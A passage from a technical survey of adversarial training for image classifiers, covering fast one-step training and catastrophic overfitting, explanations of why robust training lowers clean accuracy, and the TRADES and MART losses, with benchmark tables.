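The random start turned a useless defence into one that matched the 45.8% Mądry and colleagues had published. Wong and colleagues concluded that one-step training is as effective as PGD training, but in the last row of their results, PGD-7 training was 4.6 points more robust on the same network with the same faster training schedule. The published 45.8% came from an older recipe and a different network, so matching it was an easier test.

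They got stronger evidence that the robustness was real by running the exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues on small MNIST networks. At ε = 0.1, the solver certified 96.8% of test images for the one-step network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. The solver was too slow at ε = 0.3.

The speed claim also needs taking apart. Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in about 6 minutes, while the original PGD code took 4,966 minutes on their hardware. But they had also borrowed general methods from a competition in fast training. One was a learning rate that rises steadily and then falls, which reduces the number of epochs, and another was arithmetic at half the usual precision. With the same methods, the alternatives got much faster too:

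| Training | Passes per update | Seconds per epoch | Epochs to reach 45% | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 8 | 104.94 | 10 | 17.49 |
| Free, m = 8 | 1 | 13.08 | 80 | 17.44 |
| One step, random start | 2 | 25.36 | 15 | 6.34 |

A "pass" is one forward and one backward pass. Time per epoch is almost exactly proportional to the number of passes, with a ratio of about 8 to 1 to 2 for PGD, free and single-step training. The general methods and the smaller network cut PGD training from 4,966 minutes to 17.5. Replacing seven attack steps with one then reduced the time by less than a factor of three. Free training had the shortest epochs but needed so many that it took as long as PGD.

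On ImageNet, one-step training took about 12 hours on four GPUs, and free training took about 52. Both reached 43% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 2/255, but free training kept more clean accuracy (64.4% against 60.9%). One-step training saved part of the time by starting with smaller versions of the images.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Two rows of the one-step results above show a robust accuracy of exactly zero. Those networks became robust during training and then lost that robustness, usually within a single epoch. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Unlike robust overfitting, which is slower and affects only test images, it also eliminates robustness on the training images.

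Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such collapse in an 18-layer network trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For about 22 epochs, the one-step attack was nearly as good as PGD, with the average PGD loss never more than 5% above the average FGSM loss. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 doesn't fall, so a developer who looked only at clean and FGSM accuracy would think training had suddenly started to go very well.

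The cause lies in FGSM's assumption that the loss is linear, with the same gradient everywhere in the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

E [ cos( ∇_x L(x, y), ∇_x L(x + η, y) ) ], with η drawn at random from the ball

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In their run, alignment dropped sharply when the collapse occurred.

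The collapse seems to happen because FGSM training lowers the loss at only one corner of each ball, the one FGSM reaches. The network can lower that loss by becoming robust throughout the ball, or by bending the loss so that it is low at the corner and high somewhere in between. The training loss can be equally low either way. Early on, the loss is nearly linear, so lowering it at the corner also lowers it elsewhere. Once a bend appears, the gradient at the original image no longer leads to the worst point, and the FGSM images become easy to classify. Training on them then reinforces the bend and doesn't correct the errors that PGD would find. The one-pixel example above, in which FGSM jumped from 0 to 8 over a peak at 3, illustrates this collapsed state.

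In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed network that had been trained at 8/255, using FGSM steps of other sizes. A step of 2/255 often fooled it, but a step of 6/255 mostly failed, even though the larger step lets the attacker change the image more. The network had adapted to particular step sizes, an effect they call epsilon overfitting. Just before the collapse, the decision boundary began to wrap around both the original and the attacked image, with a region between them that the network soon misclassified.

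The problem also occurs in shallow networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, where one filter was enough to make the loss strongly nonlinear.

### What the random start does

Wong and colleagues thought that the random start helped by adding variety. Plain FGSM shifts every pixel value up or down by the full ε, while a random start also produces smaller shifts, so that the training images cover the whole ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by removing the variety from PGD training, moving every PGD example to a corner of the ball before training on it. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so variety was not necessary.

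Their own explanation is that the random start makes the perturbation shorter. Some of the step goes into undoing the random shift, and clipping removes some of the rest. For a step size of α, the typical straight-line length of the perturbation is about

√d · √( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

where d is the number of pixel values. With α = 1.25ε and ε = 8/255 this comes to about 7.1/255 · √d, while plain FGSM always has a length of 8/255 · √d. The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the length, so a perturbation 11% shorter has about 21% less error.

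If this is right, plain FGSM with a shorter step should work about as well as FGSM with a random start, and it did. Training with a step of 7/255 and no random start gave 45.35% robust accuracy, against 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% with plain FGSM at 8/255. All three runs used early stopping, so training ended before the collapse.

A shorter perturbation delays the collapse but does not prevent it. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, plain FGSM training worked up to an ε of 6/255. Training from a random start worked up to 9/255 but also fell to 0% robust accuracy at 10/255. Longer training can also bring on the collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the random start delayed it on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70.

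Length may not be the whole explanation. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the random start helps a network recover once a collapse has begun, because it occasionally lets the attack find a good direction again. In the supporting experiment, training used FGSM without a random start but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network recovered each time and ended up robust. A later method, N-FGSM, is harder to reconcile with the length argument because, according to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), it prevents the collapse by making the perturbation stronger and leaving out the projection back into the ball.

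### GradAlign

The simplest remedy is to check PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stop when it drops. Wong and colleagues did this with their plain FGSM network, but it reached only 71.14% clean accuracy and 38.86% accuracy under PGD because training stopped so early.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, goes after the bend itself. It adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

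λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇_x L(x, y), ∇_x L(x + η, y) ) ]

The penalty is zero when the gradients at the original image and at a random point in the ball have the same direction, and it grows as their directions diverge. If training lowers the loss at the corner FGSM picks by making the loss more curved inside the ball, the penalty therefore rises. As long as the loss stays nearly linear, FGSM finds points close to the worst ones, and training on them produces real robustness. The penalty adds computation because it contains gradients, and the update has to differentiate through them.

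GradAlign is most useful at large ε. At 16/255, one-step training from a random start reached 22.24% even with early stopping, while PGD-10 training reached 30.65%. GradAlign avoided the collapse there and came close to PGD-10. At the usual 8/255 there is much less to gain. These are the CIFAR-10 results on RobustBench, which also include YOPO, a 2019 method that saves time by confining most of the attack's gradient computations to the first layer:

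| Training | Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOPO | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.20% | 44.83% |
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| GradAlign | PreActResNet-18 | 79.84% | 43.93% |
| One step, random start | PreActResNet-18 | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| Free | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.11% | 41.47% |

One-step training with GradAlign is 0.7 points more robust than without it, but its clean accuracy is 3.5 points lower. The one-step methods look closer to PGD training in the table than they are. Their network was much smaller than the PGD entry's, but they benefited from later improvements in training. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained the same small network both ways, PGD-10 was about five points more accurate under a PGD attack.

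### Cheaper training since 2025

Developers of fast methods have mostly tested them on CIFAR-10 and similar datasets. In a 2026 conference paper, Teymourian and colleagues tested them on other datasets, and several failed. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, models trained with N-FGSM had 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Those trained with AAER, a 2024 method that penalises attacked images whose loss is lower than that of the originals, had 1.89%. Both methods used the best settings from earlier work. The researchers also searched for better settings, but found none that worked on PathMNIST without doing much worse on other datasets. Searching again for each dataset would take up much of the time these methods are meant to save.

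Their own method, SORA, adjusts the attack's step size to the shape of the loss. It assumes that the loss along the attack direction is roughly a parabola. If the slope is s₀ at the start and s₁ after a step of length α, the peak lies at a distance of

α / (1 − s₁/s₀)

In the one-pixel example, the slope is 0.24 at δ = 0 and 0.08 at δ = 2, so the formula gives 2 / (1 − 1/3) = 3, which is exactly where the peak is. The formula gives a long step when the loss is nearly linear, because the two slopes are almost equal, and a shorter step when the loss curves, which keeps the attack from overshooting the peak.

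The backward pass for the weight update already produces the gradient needed to calculate the slope at the attacked image, as in free training. SORA therefore uses the slopes from earlier batches to set the step size for the next one, with a fixed constant in place of α and a maximum of 2ε. It then draws the step for each colour value at random between zero and that size. On CIFAR-10 the formula nearly always gave the maximum, so the adjustment hardly mattered, but on PathMNIST the step size kept changing throughout training.

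The cosine between the same two gradients, which Teymourian and colleagues call PertAlign, can also serve as an early warning. In one FGSM training run, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. It takes almost no computation, so a developer could monitor it in any one-step method.

| Training at 8/255 | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
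|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

SORA's advantage on PathMNIST is very large. On ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, SORA is only 1.4 points more robust than AAER but has 9 points more clean accuracy. Plain FGSM training also ruined clean accuracy on both datasets, unlike on CIFAR-10. These are the developers' own tests, and PGD alone seems to overstate SORA's robustness on PathMNIST. In a separate comparison on that dataset, SORA had 45.56% accuracy under PGD-10, ten points more than under AutoAttack, while the gap between PGD-20 and AutoAttack is less than two points for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

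For large pretrained networks, memory can be as much of an obstacle as time. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) take a network that already classifies well and make it robust by changing only a small fraction of its weights. They run one epoch of adversarial training, add up the size of each weight's gradient, and select from the network's main layers the 5% of weights with the largest totals. They then freeze everything else and continue adversarial training on the selected weights.

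They tested this on ViT-B, an image network with 85 million weights, using CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Updating 3.6% of the weights gave 41.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 41.16% for updating all of them, but clean accuracy fell from 85.04% to 82.55%. LoRA, a common method that freezes the network and trains small added matrices, reached 38.63% under AutoAttack. The choice of weights mattered, since updating a random 5% gave only 11.92% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 44.41% for the selected weights.

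Sparse training reduced peak memory from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB. Training time stayed at about 4.8 hours for 40 epochs, because every update still runs the full attack and computes all the gradients before discarding most of them. The robustness result was less favourable on other networks. Under AutoAttack, sparse training was 2.1 points less robust than full training on ViT-S, a smaller version of the same design, and 2.7 points less robust on Swin-B, another large image network.

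## Why robust training lowers accuracy on clean images

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network by 7.9 percentage points. Researchers disagree about why this happens. No training method can recover all of the lost accuracy if the image data itself forces a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness, but the drop may disappear as training improves if it comes from limited data or from the way networks learn.

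### The size of the loss

Papers on robust models rarely report the clean accuracy that the same network would reach with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added this comparison for 186 models on RobustBench. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinarily trained model of any design reaches 99.5%, and the robust models at 8/255 were 12.0 points below it on average. This gap overstates the effect of robust training, because most of these networks would have scored below 99.5% even with ordinary training. The largest gap, 54.8 points, was for a network with only five layers.

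For 90 of the models, Bunzel found a published score for an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture. CIFAR-100, in the third row, is a dataset of small images like those in CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

| Dataset and limit on the change | Models | Mean loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 41 | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance of 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
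| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 10 | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 8.5 points |

The average accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 matches the loss that Mądry and colleagues saw on their wide network. This average is uncertain by about a point because the published scores come from different training recipes. For an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10, a common network, Bunzel uses an accuracy of 96.00%, while RobustBench lists 94.78%. The smallest CIFAR-10 loss, 2.2 points, corresponds to a leaderboard entry with only 1.35% accuracy under AutoAttack, so it is not evidence that a network can become robust with little loss of accuracy.

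On CIFAR-100, the loss in clean accuracy ranges from 6.9 to 21.5 points, and both extremes come from the same architecture, WideResNet-28-10. On RobustBench, the model with the smaller loss has 73.85% clean accuracy and 39.18% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the one with the larger loss has 59.23% and 28.42%. The first was trained with 50 million synthetic images, which the normally trained baseline did not have. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on how the network is trained, and a larger loss does not necessarily bring more robustness.

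### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task in which some loss of clean accuracy is provably unavoidable. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = 3/√d.

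With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, and the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01. Its sign is wrong only if it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean toward zero, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time.

Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. If the attacker shifts all the weak features by this amount towards the other class, the mean of their average moves from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the classifier is right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

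The classifier with the highest possible clean accuracy combines the sign of the strong feature with the weak average, giving each the weight that its reliability justifies. It relies mostly on the weak features, because together they carry much more information:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a shift of 2η |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Both kinds, combined for clean accuracy | 99.95% | 0.6% |
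| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit for every possible classifier. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against shifts of 2η or more is at most

δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

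The limit exists because the attack can give one class the weak features of the other. An attacked example of class +1 whose strong feature is correct has a strong feature of +1 and weak features with a mean of −η. A clean example of class −1 looks the same when its strong feature is wrong. A classifier that predicts +1 for such an input is right about the attacked example and wrong about the clean one. The strong feature is correct 19 times as often as it is wrong, so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

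More training data can't remove this conflict, because it comes from the data distribution itself. Its size depends on how far the attacker can shift each feature. With a limit of η/2, the classifier that combines both kinds of feature keeps 97.0% accuracy under attack, so very little conflict remains. The conflict also requires an imperfect strong feature, because if p were 1, that feature would give 100% accuracy with or without an attack.

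To compare the model with real images, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight to features only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored features whose correlation fell below a threshold. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when they kept only the more strongly correlated features. As they added weaker ones, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. These results fit the model well, but linear classifiers of digits are much simpler than deep networks trained on photographs.

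### Predictive features that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for features of this kind in photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

and robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed change δ to each image:

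E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. In the task above, a shift of 0.06 lowers the strong feature's average from 0.90 to 0.84. The same shift lowers a weak feature's average from 0.03 to −0.03, so the weak feature now points to the wrong class.

Their main experiment tested whether a network could learn from non-robust features alone. They altered each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labeled the altered image with that class. For example, an altered image of a dog that the network classified as a cat was labeled "cat" in the new training set, although it still looked like a dog to a person.

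After training on this set, a new network correctly classified 63.3% of normal CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% from guessing. The visible content of the training images had almost no relation to their labels, so the network must have learned mainly from the small alterations. For example, what it learned from dogs altered towards "cat" helped it recognise real cats.

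The alterations might also have shifted the visible features slightly towards the target class. To rule this out as the main explanation, Ilyas and colleagues ran a second version in which every image of a class received the same wrong label, such as "cat" for every dog. A network that relied on visible features would classify normal images of dogs as cats. The network trained on this version still classified 43.7% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly. On Restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet classes, accuracy was 87.9% for the first version and 64.4% for the second, compared with 96.6% after ordinary training.

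They also tried to remove the non-robust features from a training set. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and altered it until both images produced about the same activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the altered images produced a network with substantial robustness. When they used an ordinary network to make the images instead, the network trained on them had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

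These experiments suggest how robust training could lower clean accuracy. Ordinary training lets the network use any feature that helps predict the label, while adversarial training discourages it from relying on features that an attacker can reverse. If the remaining features contain less information about the label, the network makes more mistakes on clean images.

But the experiments don't prove that the remaining features are insufficient. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task with non-robust features where a classifier can still be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Robust training finds that classifier, while ordinary training finds one that is accurate but fragile.

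Non-robust features may not account for every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples "adversarial bugs" if they exploit blind spots in a particular network's weights without directly using such features. Correcting such a blind spot need not lower clean accuracy, because the network doesn't have to give up any useful information.

### How far apart the classes are

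Some loss would be unavoidable if an attacker could turn an image of one class into an image of another within the allowed change. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked how close images of different classes are. They measured the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest difference between any two corresponding pixel values. SVHN, in the third row, contains photographs of house numbers, and all values are in steps of 1/255:

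| Dataset | Allowed change | Closest pair, both from the training set | Closest pair, one from the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

The closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes are 54 apart. Two balls of radius 8 can meet only if their centres are at most 16 apart, so balls around images of different classes never overlap. This comparison excludes a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

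Yang and colleagues then proved that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes of up to r. It assigns each input to the nearest class. An attacked image is at most r from its own class and at least 2r − r = r from every other class. If all CIFAR-10 images were as far apart as the measured ones, an image attacked at 8/255 would be at most 8/255 from its own class and at least 46/255 from any other.

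Building this classifier would require knowing every image that could belong to each class, but a training set contains only a sample. A new photograph of a cat may be closer to a dog in the training set than to any cat there, even though it is more than 50 steps from both. So the theorem shows that a robust classifier exists, not that a network can learn one. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an algorithm can learn a perfectly accurate one, but argues that learning a classifier with both properties may still be infeasible.

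Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off "is not intrinsic" in image classification. They object that the classes overlap in the task Tsipras and colleagues invented, because the strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong class and the Gaussian features can take any value. They add that the task's limit on robust accuracy applies only to shifts of at least 2η, and argue that typical attacks change images by much less than the distance between classes.

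Yang and colleagues' measurements can't rule out a conflict between accuracy and robustness, however, because a sample from the invented task would also look well separated, even though no classifier for that task can be both highly accurate and robust. Suppose the sample contains 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each. Any two examples of different classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the attack changes each feature by only 0.06. The ℓ∞ distance depends only on the largest difference, and among thousands of noisy features there is nearly always a large one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances between collected images don't guarantee perfect results on the whole distribution.

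Their training results are more informative about where the loss occurs. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies at 8/255, with a 10-step PGD attack:

| Training | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | PGD-10, training images | PGD-10, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |

The PGD-trained network classifies its own training images accurately and resists PGD attacks on most of them, so it is flexible enough to do both. Nearly all of the 10.3-point drop in clean accuracy appears only on new images. The pattern is weaker on Restricted ImageNet, where PGD training lowered clean test accuracy by 3.1 points and about half of that drop was already present on the training images.

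### The cost of limited data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain how accuracy on new images can fall even when accuracy and robustness don't conflict. They assume that an allowed change to an image never alters the correct answer and that the model can represent the true rule. Such a model would be both accurate and robust if it had unlimited data, but when data is limited, adding altered examples to the training set can make its predictions worse, even if those examples are correctly labelled.

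They show this with a linear model with three weights. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1), so the correct answer is the sum of the input's first and third numbers. The only training example is the input (0, 0, 1) with the answer 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and training is assumed to choose the one with the smallest length, which is (0, 0, 1). The model then has the first weight wrong and the other two right.

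Adding the input (1, 1, 0), whose correct answer is also 1, forces the first two weights to add up to 1. The shortest solution splits that total equally, giving (0.5, 0.5, 1). The error in the first weight falls from 1 to 0.5, but the second weight, which was correct before, now has an error of 0.5.

Whether the extra example helps depends on which inputs vary most. Suppose the three inputs vary independently around zero, with a variance of 1 for the first and 10 for the second. The average squared error is 1 × 1² = 1 with only the original example and 1 × 0.5² + 10 × 0.5² = 2.75 with the extra one, so the model predicts worse despite fitting more correct data. Here the extra example increases the error whenever the second input has more than three times the variance of the first.

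Their second illustration fits a smooth curve to a staircase. A few points from the staircase lie close to a straight line, so the smoothest curve through them is nearly straight and predicts quite well everywhere. Robust training adds points just left and right of each original point, at the same height. The curve now has to be flat around each original point, and the smoothest such curve predicts badly where there are few points. With enough points, it would follow the whole staircase.

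If this explanation is right, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank with more labelled images. They also added 500,000 unlabelled images, using an ordinary network to label them. With this larger set, adversarial training reached 91.8% clean accuracy and ordinary training reached 96.4%, a gap of 4.6 points, compared with 7.9 points in the results of Mądry and colleagues. The extra images may not explain the whole improvement, since the method also changed the training loss.

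### Which explanations can hold together

The theorems start from different assumptions, so they don't contradict one another. But the tasks that Tsipras and Raghunathan describe can't both accurately model the same dataset at the same perturbation size, because with unlimited data the loss of clean accuracy remains in Tsipras's task and disappears in Raghunathan's. Non-robust features are compatible with either task. A network can use them because they contain information that it can't get elsewhere, or because it learned them first.

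For photographs, people are the best evidence that robustness and clean accuracy don't have to conflict permanently. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that a person can classify images accurately and isn't affected by changes too small to see, so an accurate and robust classifier must exist. Tsipras and colleagues had already questioned the common assumption that people prove this. On some benchmarks people are less accurate than ordinary networks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a network as robust as a person might have to be a few points less accurate on clean images. Even then, the loss on harder datasets could be much smaller than it is now, if people do well on them.

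Network size also contributes. Raghunathan and colleagues cite Nakkiran's (2019) explanation that an accurate and robust classifier exists but the model is too simple to represent it. This fits the smaller drop in clean accuracy that Mądry and colleagues saw on their wider CIFAR-10 network. It can't explain the drop on a network that fits its training images almost perfectly, such as the one Yang and colleagues trained.

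Experiments give mixed support to the finite-data explanation, which predicts that the loss in clean accuracy shrinks with more training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST when the training set was very small. The benefit faded as they added images, and clean accuracy eventually fell below that of ordinary training. Raghunathan and colleagues saw the accuracy loss shrink with more data on CIFAR-10. Both results could be right if the loss first grows and then shrinks as data is added. Min and colleagues (2020) proved that this happens in a simple model when the allowed changes to the inputs are small, but that when they are large, a loss remains even with unlimited data. Raghunathan and colleagues note that Min's group confirmed these trends only in simulations.

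More recent measurements suggest that part of the accuracy loss brings no robustness. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255. They identified the training images that the network classified correctly but misclassified under an attack of only 0.8/255. For these images, they reduced the training perturbation to 0.8/255 or removed it. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and a suitable reduction raised clean accuracy. When they did the same to the other images, robustness fell sharply.

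They conclude that full-strength perturbations near the decision boundary make the boundary more complicated without helping the network classify new images. This supports the view that current training methods cause some of the accuracy loss, but it doesn't show that a better method could remove all of it. For a simple task with two Gaussian classes, they also prove that additional unlabelled examples can close a gap between clean and robust performance caused by limited data.

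On RobustBench, clean and robust accuracy have risen together for the same architecture. A WideResNet-28-10 from 2019 has 87.11% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 54.92% under AutoAttack, while a 2023 version trained with 20 million synthetic images has 92.44% and 67.31%. The older model was therefore far from the best this architecture could do. The stronger models still show a tradeoff, as another 2023 version reaches 93.69% clean accuracy but only 63.89% under AutoAttack. Both 2023 models remain below the 94.78% clean accuracy of the same architecture with ordinary training, which used no synthetic images.

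## Methods for balancing clean and robust accuracy

With PGD training, a developer can adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy only indirectly, by changing the size of the training perturbation. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) introduced TRADES, whose loss has one term for clean accuracy, another for robustness, and a weight that sets the balance between them.

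### Splitting the robust error

The robust error is 100% minus the robust accuracy, so it includes every image that the network gets wrong without an attack. The other robust errors are images that the network classifies correctly but that an allowed change can push across the decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues call the share of these images the boundary error:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

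Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network had a clean error of 12.7%. PGD-20 pushed another 41.5% of the images across the decision boundary, so the network's robust error was at least 54.2%.

Robust error is the sum of clean error and boundary error, and lowering one can raise the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which points lie on a line and their class alternates in intervals of width ε. A classifier that follows the intervals has no clean error, but an attacker can move every point into a neighbouring interval, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a clean error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%. The example is extreme because an allowed change can alter the true class of every point. Yang and colleagues found that the classes in CIFAR-10 are much farther apart than in this example.

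Both errors are counts, which have no useful gradient, so training needs smooth functions in their place. In a two-class problem with labels of +1 and −1, the sign of a score f(x) gives the answer. A change from x to x′ crosses the boundary if the two scores have opposite signs, which makes f(x)·f(x′) negative. The function φ(a) = log₂(1 + exp(−a)) is always positive, and it is at least 1 when a is zero or negative. Its average is therefore at least as large as the boundary error:

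boundary error ≤ E [ max_(x′) φ( f(x) · f(x′) / λ ) ], for any positive λ

Zhang and colleagues combined this with a known bound on the clean error and proved that no tighter bound holds for all data distributions and classifiers. Their proof covers only two classes, and they describe the extension to more classes as a heuristic.

### The TRADES loss and its attack

For any number of classes, the loss for an image x with label y is

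L(x, y) + β · max_(x′) KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

L is the cross-entropy on the clean image, and p(x) stands for the probabilities that the network gives the classes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image, so the clean loss is 0.11. If an attack lowers the probability to 0.6, the divergence is 0.23. If it lowers the probability to 0.4, which changes the predicted class, the divergence is 0.55. Multiplying these divergences by β = 6 gives penalties of 1.4 and 3.3.

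Zhang and colleagues write the weight as 1/λ and use the cross-entropy between the two distributions, which has its maximum at the same x′. The form with β and the KL divergence is now more common, although some papers, including the one by Raghunathan and colleagues, reverse the two distributions.

The attack in the training loop is PGD, modified to maximize the divergence between the predicted probabilities for the clean and perturbed images, without using the label. This divergence is at its minimum, zero, at the clean image, so the gradient there is also zero and an attack starting from that point could not move. Zhang and colleagues therefore first added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 of the pixel range. On CIFAR-10 they then took 10 steps of 0.007 with ε = 0.031, which is about 7.9/255.

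The penalty doesn't use the label, so it also works on unlabelled images. Adversarial logit pairing also compares the outputs for a clean and an attacked image, but it uses logits and creates the attacked image by raising the ordinary loss.

### Choosing β

Zhang and colleagues trained networks with different values of β and attacked them with PGD. They used an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) for CIFAR-10, and a small convolutional network with ε = 0.1 for MNIST:

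| β | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 99.24% | 95.57% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, increasing β from 0.1 to 1 raises robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4. Increasing it from 3 to 5 raises robust accuracy by only 1 point and lowers clean accuracy by 2. On MNIST, β hardly affects clean accuracy.

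With β = 6 and the wide network that Mądry and colleagues had used, TRADES reached 84.92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56.61% under PGD-20. A version of the method came first among about 2,000 entries in a 2018 competition where attackers could see only the models' answers. According to RobustBench, AutoAttack lowers the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy to 53.08% at ε = 0.031. This is still 9 points higher than the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network, which has 2.2 points more clean accuracy. In some TRADES runs, PGD alone can overestimate robust accuracy by much more, a problem that *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines.

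Much of the 9-point difference probably comes from the training recipe. When Wang and colleagues used the same code to train models with both methods for *Robust Alignment*, TRADES was only 0.9 points more robust than PGD training under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was 3.3 points lower on ResNet-18 and 2.1 points lower on WideResNet-28-10. Developers may not need a special loss to exchange clean accuracy for robustness. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) cite a 2020 finding by Gowal and colleagues that ordinary adversarial training can reach a comparable balance with a different training radius.

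### Images the network already gets wrong

The TRADES penalty applies to every image, including those that the network misclassifies without an attack. For these, it rewards the network for keeping its wrong answer under attack, while the clean term pushes it towards the right one. MART, which another group led by Yisen Wang published in 2020, treats such images differently. Its main term is a loss on attacked images, as in PGD training, with an addition that lowers the probability of the most likely wrong class. It then adds the KL penalty, with a separate weight for each image:

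(1 − p_y(x)) · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

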